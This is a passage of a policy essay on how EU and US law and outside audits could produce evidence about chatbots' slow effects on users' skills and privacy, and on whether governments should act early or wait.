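Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadline as 15 days after they learn of an incident, or 10 if someone has died. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A pupil's loss of the ability to follow a long argument fits none of these, and the company would not learn of it on a particular day, so the deadline would have no clear start. Unlawful reuse of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but only if a high-risk system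 was involved.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, have separate duties. Most of the large ones have signed a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help them comply. Every signatory must assess the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation is the closest of these to an effect on judgement. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, and to society as a whole, but each company decides which of these risks are systemic. A company could reasonably conclude that nobody has shown deskilling to be a systemic risk, and it would then not have to collect the data that might show that it is.

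The Digital Services Act is broader. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess each year how their services affect fundamental rights, public health, children and users' mental well-being, and independent auditors then check their work. A slow effect on children's attention could well be covered. Since October 2025, approved researchers studying such risks have also been able to request a company's internal data through a national regulator. Of these laws, this one probably offers the best legal route to usage records.

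These duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the chatbot itself or a service that includes it, such as X, which includes Grok. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in 2025. A small companion app would stay below the threshold even if its users talked to it for hours a day and it affected them strongly.

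EU data protection law deals with secondary use most directly. In general, a company may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected the data for, unless people consent or another law allows it. The company must also write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If it planned to use conversations to target advertisements, the assessment should identify the problem. But the company writes the assessment itself and need not publish it. It can also assess only the uses it knows about, so an assessment from 2023 could not have covered the buyer that Character.AI found in 2026.

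American state laws on companion chatbots mostly address emergencies. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, companies must also tell California each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean more crises or better detection, and it would not show whether a teenager's judgement had weakened. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars companies, with some exceptions, from selling or sharing what users type, but it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that someone uses as a therapist.

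### Usage records and outcomes in different hands

AI companies hold the usage records, but schools have the exam results, health services have the diagnoses, and statistics offices have records of jobs and incomes.

Suppose that 2,000 of a city's 10,000 pupils use a chatbot heavily and have fallen 0.3 standard deviations behind the level they would otherwise have reached. The school authority sees the city's average fall by 0.06 standard deviations, which it could easily attribute to a harder exam. The company sees 2,000 customers who come back every day. Only someone who could match the two sets of records would find that the heavy users had fallen behind, and the records would not show why.

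A statistics office could match pupils' AI use with their exam results. The company would send a code for each pupil with a label such as "heavy use", the schools would send the same codes with exam scores, and the office would publish only averages. Nobody would have to share the text of a chat. But this would still be a secondary use of the data, because pupils typed their questions to get help with homework, not to take part in a study. The EU's amended AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data, such as health information, to detect and correct bias, but they may not pass the data to anyone else and must delete them afterwards. The Act has no similar exception for studying effects on thinking, so researchers who needed sensitive data would need another legal basis, such as consent.

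Regulators can see more than researchers can. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcing the AI Act for chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to keep data. But it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it presumably couldn't give usage records to an education ministry for a study of reading.

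Governments elsewhere often depend on companies to share data voluntarily. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, found that government specialists mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It also found no common standard for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, even the developer cannot see how they use it.

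### What outside evaluators can obtain

Major AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). As the title suggests, access may not be enough. An evaluator could read every safety procedure and interview the staff, yet learn nothing about users' skills if the company had never measured them. An evaluator who sees only the data the company selects also can't tell what is missing. To produce evidence on skills, evaluators would have to choose which outcome to measure and which comparison group to use, and be free to publish results the company disliked.

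The kind of access researchers need depends on what they are studying. The EU's code of practice asks companies to give independent evaluators free access to their models. That access helps them test whether a model can assist with a cyberattack, but researchers studying how AI affects pupils' algebra need records of use and exam results. Anthropic's pilot with outside research groups came closer to providing such data because it drew on real conversations, but it did not follow individuals.

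Evaluators could instead start with what happened to the people affected. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that evaluating a system in use mostly requires data on outcomes and seldom requires access to a model's inner workings. They draw mainly on audits by their own organisation, Eticas. One was of a Latin American government's system that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Its reported AUC was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the auditors compared its alerts with what had happened to the children, they found that it had missed about one in four of those whom the authorities separated from their families. The developers had also chosen to predict separation because the model predicted it best, although many children suffer serious harm without being separated.

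A second audit covered an AI system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The auditors compared its predictions with the outcomes of 2,874 patients. Among the patients aged 18 to 39 that it flagged as at risk, the system was correct for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women.

Both audits show what outcome data can reveal, but they depended on cooperation. The first team had broad access to a ministry's data, and in Brazil the developer supplied the hospital records. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, it could not get access and published only its method and its human rights findings. The two systems that were audited also made predictions about particular people, and an institution had recorded whether those predictions came true. Such audits are better at finding wrong predictions than slow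 changes in the people who use a product, because no institution records, for example, how well a pupil would have written without a chatbot.

An audit also has little effect if nobody can read it. Eticas delivered its report on the child-risk system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. A legal duty to publish may not solve this. New York City requires yearly bias audits from employers that use hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one.

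Medicine offers a more encouraging precedent. In 2005, leading medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, which found that 57% reported a benefit before registration became mandatory and 8% did afterwards. Other changes over those years may have contributed, but the drop suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise. An AI company could do the same if it can choose which of its monitoring results to publish.

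### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", and it closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. The UN panel described the same dilemma in its first report, in July 2026, but this is not quite independent confirmation, because the panel cites the safety report on this point and Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, co-chairs the panel.

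The panel also writes that existing evidence on how AI affects people and societies captures "snapshots", such as engagement figures and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". This gap matters for slow effects, and Bengio and colleagues likewise found little long-term evidence on how AI affects human autonomy. For example, the panel warns that people who let AI replace mental effort may think less critically, and cites a 2025 study by Michael Gerlich. But that study relied mainly on a one-time survey, so it can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first.

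The dilemma does not by itself favour acting early. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" when he launched the report, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. This was his own political conclusion. The panel's mandate is to inform policy, not prescribe it, and its members do not speak for the UN. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, but a year is too short to gather the missing evidence on effects that take many years to develop.

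### Acting early, adapting or waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue for acting on partial evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Companies control much of the evidence about their products, so a government that demands proof before it regulates gives them a reason not to look for harm. One of their precedents is tobacco, which studies had linked to lung cancer by the early 1950s. Cigarette companies spent decades funding research into other possible causes and calling for more proof. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Casper and colleagues would begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register models, report incidents and publish the results of monitoring after release.

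The comparison with tobacco has limits. Heavy smokers were many times more likely than non-smokers to die of lung cancer, whereas the experiments on AI and learning have found mostly modest effects, some beneficial. Cigarettes also had no benefit comparable to that of a good tutor. These differences are strong reasons not to ban chatbots on present evidence, but much weaker reasons to oppose reporting duties, which would also reveal benefits.

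Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, because people and institutions take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Governments should therefore favour measures that help under many possible futures. To protect thinking, this could mean supervised exams without AI, lessons in finding a chatbot's mistakes, and regular practice for doctors without AI tools. To protect privacy, companies could store less data, so that a leak or sale exposes less. These measures can work before anyone has established the cause of a harm. For example, an exam without AI is useful whether pupils have lost a skill through chatbots or for another reason.

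But people can adapt only to changes they notice, and pupils in the Turkish experiment did not notice that they had learned less. Resilience also does little for someone whose private conversations have already leaked. The UN panel thinks AI has shortened adoption from decades to months, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying a tool from relying on it, and say reliance develops more slowly. That is a fair answer for hospitals and large companies, but a weaker one for a teenager, who can start to rely on a chatbot in a week without asking anyone.

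People who would wait for firmer findings can point out that early rules also do harm. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and it acknowledged in the amending law that this lack of readiness had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Rules can also require the wrong measurement. If a law had required every AI tutor to pass a test of "scaffolding", companies would now be optimising a score on which experts barely agree. Rules that protect one interest can also damage another. A ban on companion chatbots for children may lead companies to check everyone's age and therefore collect identity documents. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

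But unless somebody has a duty to record a baseline now, waiting until 2030 may not produce firmer findings. The EU's postponement amended the AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force, which also weakens the argument that early mistakes are permanent.

The case for acting early is strongest for measures that would be easy to reverse but impossible to carry out later, such as recording pupils' skills before their schools adopt an AI tutor. It is weakest for bans, which would also remove the benefits and leave researchers with nothing to study. Limits on how long companies keep conversations are harder to judge. A rule that made companies delete chats after 30 days would protect users from leaks, court orders and future buyers of the company. But it would also destroy the records researchers need to study five years of use, unless the company first reduced each chat to a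 few labels or the user agreed to donate it.
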